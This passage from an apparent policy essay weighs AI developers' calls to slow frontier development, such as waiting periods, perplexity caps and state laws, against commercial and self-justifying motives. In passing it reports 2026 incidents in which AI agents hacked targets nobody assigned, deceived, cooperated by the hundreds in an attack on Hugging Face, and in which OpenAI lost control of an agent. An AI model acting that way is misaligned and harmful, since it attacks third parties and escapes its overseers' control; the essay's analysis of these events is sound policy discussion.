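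Anthropic also began to test a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art, it won't use that model for research on making the next one more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. A company that waited three months while its competitors didn't might fall behind, but 14 days is too short to show whether Anthropic would accept the rule it recommends.

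A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much more intelligent than people AI should become. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. A week earlier, Kahn's *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist had proposed using this measure to coordinate a slowdown. OpenAI said it would publish its own figures. An agreed measure would help with a problem in the test ban talks, where the two sides couldn't agree on the size of what they were limiting. But danger doesn't rise in fixed proportion to how well a model predicts text, so someone would still have to decide where to set the limit.

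### What the warnings did and what the incidents did

Hassabis made his proposal in mid-July, just before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Amodei had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving much too fast for political institutions, which he compared to Tolkien's slow-speaking tree Treebeard. These ideas were available before the public knew about the attack, but governments did little with them.

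Policymakers then moved faster. By 7 August, ten days after the employee letter but more than a month before Amodei's essay, the White House was planning to vet the most capable models before their general release (Siegler, 2026, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*). On 3 September the main sponsors of three state AI safety laws published *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), which called the recent behaviour of AI agents a "warning shot". The statement began with the agents' hacking and deception, not with their developers' fears.

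The record since 2023 is consistent with this. In the earlier years, warnings, including the 2024 letter, came without a serious incident and had little visible effect on federal policy. Nobody has observed an incident without any warnings, so it is impossible to say how much the warnings contributed. Models also became more capable over the same period, which would have worried officials anyway.

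Experts still had to explain the incidents. A hacked website is not unusual, and few people could have worked out from the damage that hundreds of AI agents had cooperated to cause it. METR's researchers found this by examining the agents' messages. Their work was like the discovery of strontium in children's teeth, while the general warnings were more like Pauling's petition.

All but one of the pauses fit this pattern. OpenAI paused after incidents at OpenAI. Anthropic's delay in November, by Amodei's account, did not follow an incident at Anthropic, so it is the best example of a belief about responsibility changing what a company did. But the attack on Hugging Face was one of the two things that had changed Amodei's mind.

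### Belief, business and self-justification

Alberto notes that people have read Amodei's essay as everything from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share offering to a proposal that doesn't go nearly far enough. The simplest reading is that he meant what he wrote, because he was working on the risks of AI in 2016, years before Anthropic existed, and supported regulation long before the company prepared to sell shares.

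Good evidence also supports the commercial interpretation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. If all companies slow by the same amount, the leading company keeps its lead. Amodei wrote that pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and the sequel appeared 11 days later.

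Even the delay may have been good for business. Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and that only 27 per cent of this served paid use. Much of the rest went on training, research and free users, so training more slowly could raise profits. The sequel warned about the dangers of AI, but it also worked as an advertisement for AI, because it mentioned replacing outside software with Anthropic's own, which Claude had helped to write faster. Mynavi News reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day.

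A more specific charge is that large companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. Two state laws that Amodei cites, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, impose obligations only on developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that this threshold spares them. They could be right if, for instance, their customers or investors expect them to meet the same standards.

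But some of Amodei's proposals would be strange for a company that mainly wanted protection. He thinks federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and that companies should still be liable for careless harm even if they followed the rules. A large company would normally prefer one national rule and less liability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes and supports both positions. The details of a real bill could still favour Anthropic, and Amodei had published only an early outline.

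Unlike the commercial reading, the self-justification reading allows that the speaker is sincere. On this view, warning about AI makes it easier to go on building it, since a person who warns can feel more responsible than a rival who doesn't. In *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, Landymore (2026) joked that it would help if Altman knew someone who could do something about it. Mowshowitz argues that Amodei has to believe that careful work can make the risks very small, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy.

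This shows that Amodei has a motive for the belief, but not that the belief is false. A better test is whether he has said what would change his mind. He writes that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop", and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. Neither company says what evidence would be enough or who would judge it. Each would have to act against its own interests when that was hardest, as OpenAI would have had to do under its old promise to help a rival that was close to success.

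Amodei defends Anthropic's participation in the AI race as a "Race to the Top", in which its good practices spread to its rivals. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. OpenAI's promise to accept embedded evaluators is a public example of this kind of influence. The recruits' accounts are weaker evidence because, as Mowshowitz says, people who want to join Anthropic may name whatever they think the company's staff want to hear. Mowshowitz also objects that Anthropic's leading position makes its rivals hurry as well as imitate it.

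### Evidence that would separate the motives

Losses are the most useful evidence when they are voluntary and bring no matching benefit. By this standard, Coxon's lost shares are strong evidence. Anthropic's refusal of the Department of War's terms is fairly strong evidence too, though it may also have impressed customers and recruits. OpenAI says that its September pause had a "real competitive cost", but it had just lost control of an agent, and continuing might have been more expensive. Anthropic lost some time through the six-week delay but may have saved some money.

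Another kind of evidence is whether a company keeps a promise after it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic's record here is mixed. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped this pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A promise to pause only when ahead gives the public no protection when the race is close, which is when the race model predicts the most danger, though a defender could argue that pausing alone while others race achieves little.

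Several things could improve the evidence within a year or so. If Anthropic's safeguards were not ready in January, a second delay would be stronger evidence than the first, because investors would be expecting the new model. The embedded evaluators could publish a finding that embarrassed their hosts. Congress could take up a bill with a 60-day waiting period, and the companies' lobbyists could support it, keep quiet or try to weaken it. Private documents would also help. Altman's 2015 email about Google became public only through a lawsuit, and it is better evidence of what he thought than anything he has written for publication.

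Developers' motives matter less for some policy decisions than for others. Karpf's objection to industry self-regulation would hold even if Amodei were entirely sincere, because a sincere company would still be judging its own conduct. A government that can inspect the models and stop a training run doesn't need to know why the company invited oversight.

### Researchers who think the warnings distort policy

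Some researchers think the warnings themselves do harm. When well-known figures called for a pause in 2023, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and three of her co-authors replied that talk of imagined future minds drew attention away from harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would spread through society gradually, like earlier technologies. They thought policies designed for superintelligence, such as limiting powerful AI to a few developers, could make society more fragile, so they preferred strengthening its defences against many kinds of failure.

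Part of this case weakened in 2026, when AI agents attacked targets that nobody had told them to attack, so loss of control is no longer purely imaginary. The worry about concentrated power has become stronger, because the people proposing limits run the companies that would be in the strongest position under those limits. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is still good, since better computer security would help against both AI agents and human criminals.

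These critics also raise two possible explanations for the hacks, a distinction that the executives' warnings tend to hide. Alberto says the hacks might show an uncontrollable technology or just ordinary negligence across the industry. He says the difference doesn't matter for his argument, but it matters a great deal for policy. If the technology can't yet be controlled, slowing everyone down makes sense. If OpenAI could have isolated its agents and failed to, the case for security rules and liability is stronger, and other companies need not slow down on that account. Both explanations may be true. But an executive who speaks of the dangers of AI in general draws more attention to the first than to the second, for which his company would have to answer.
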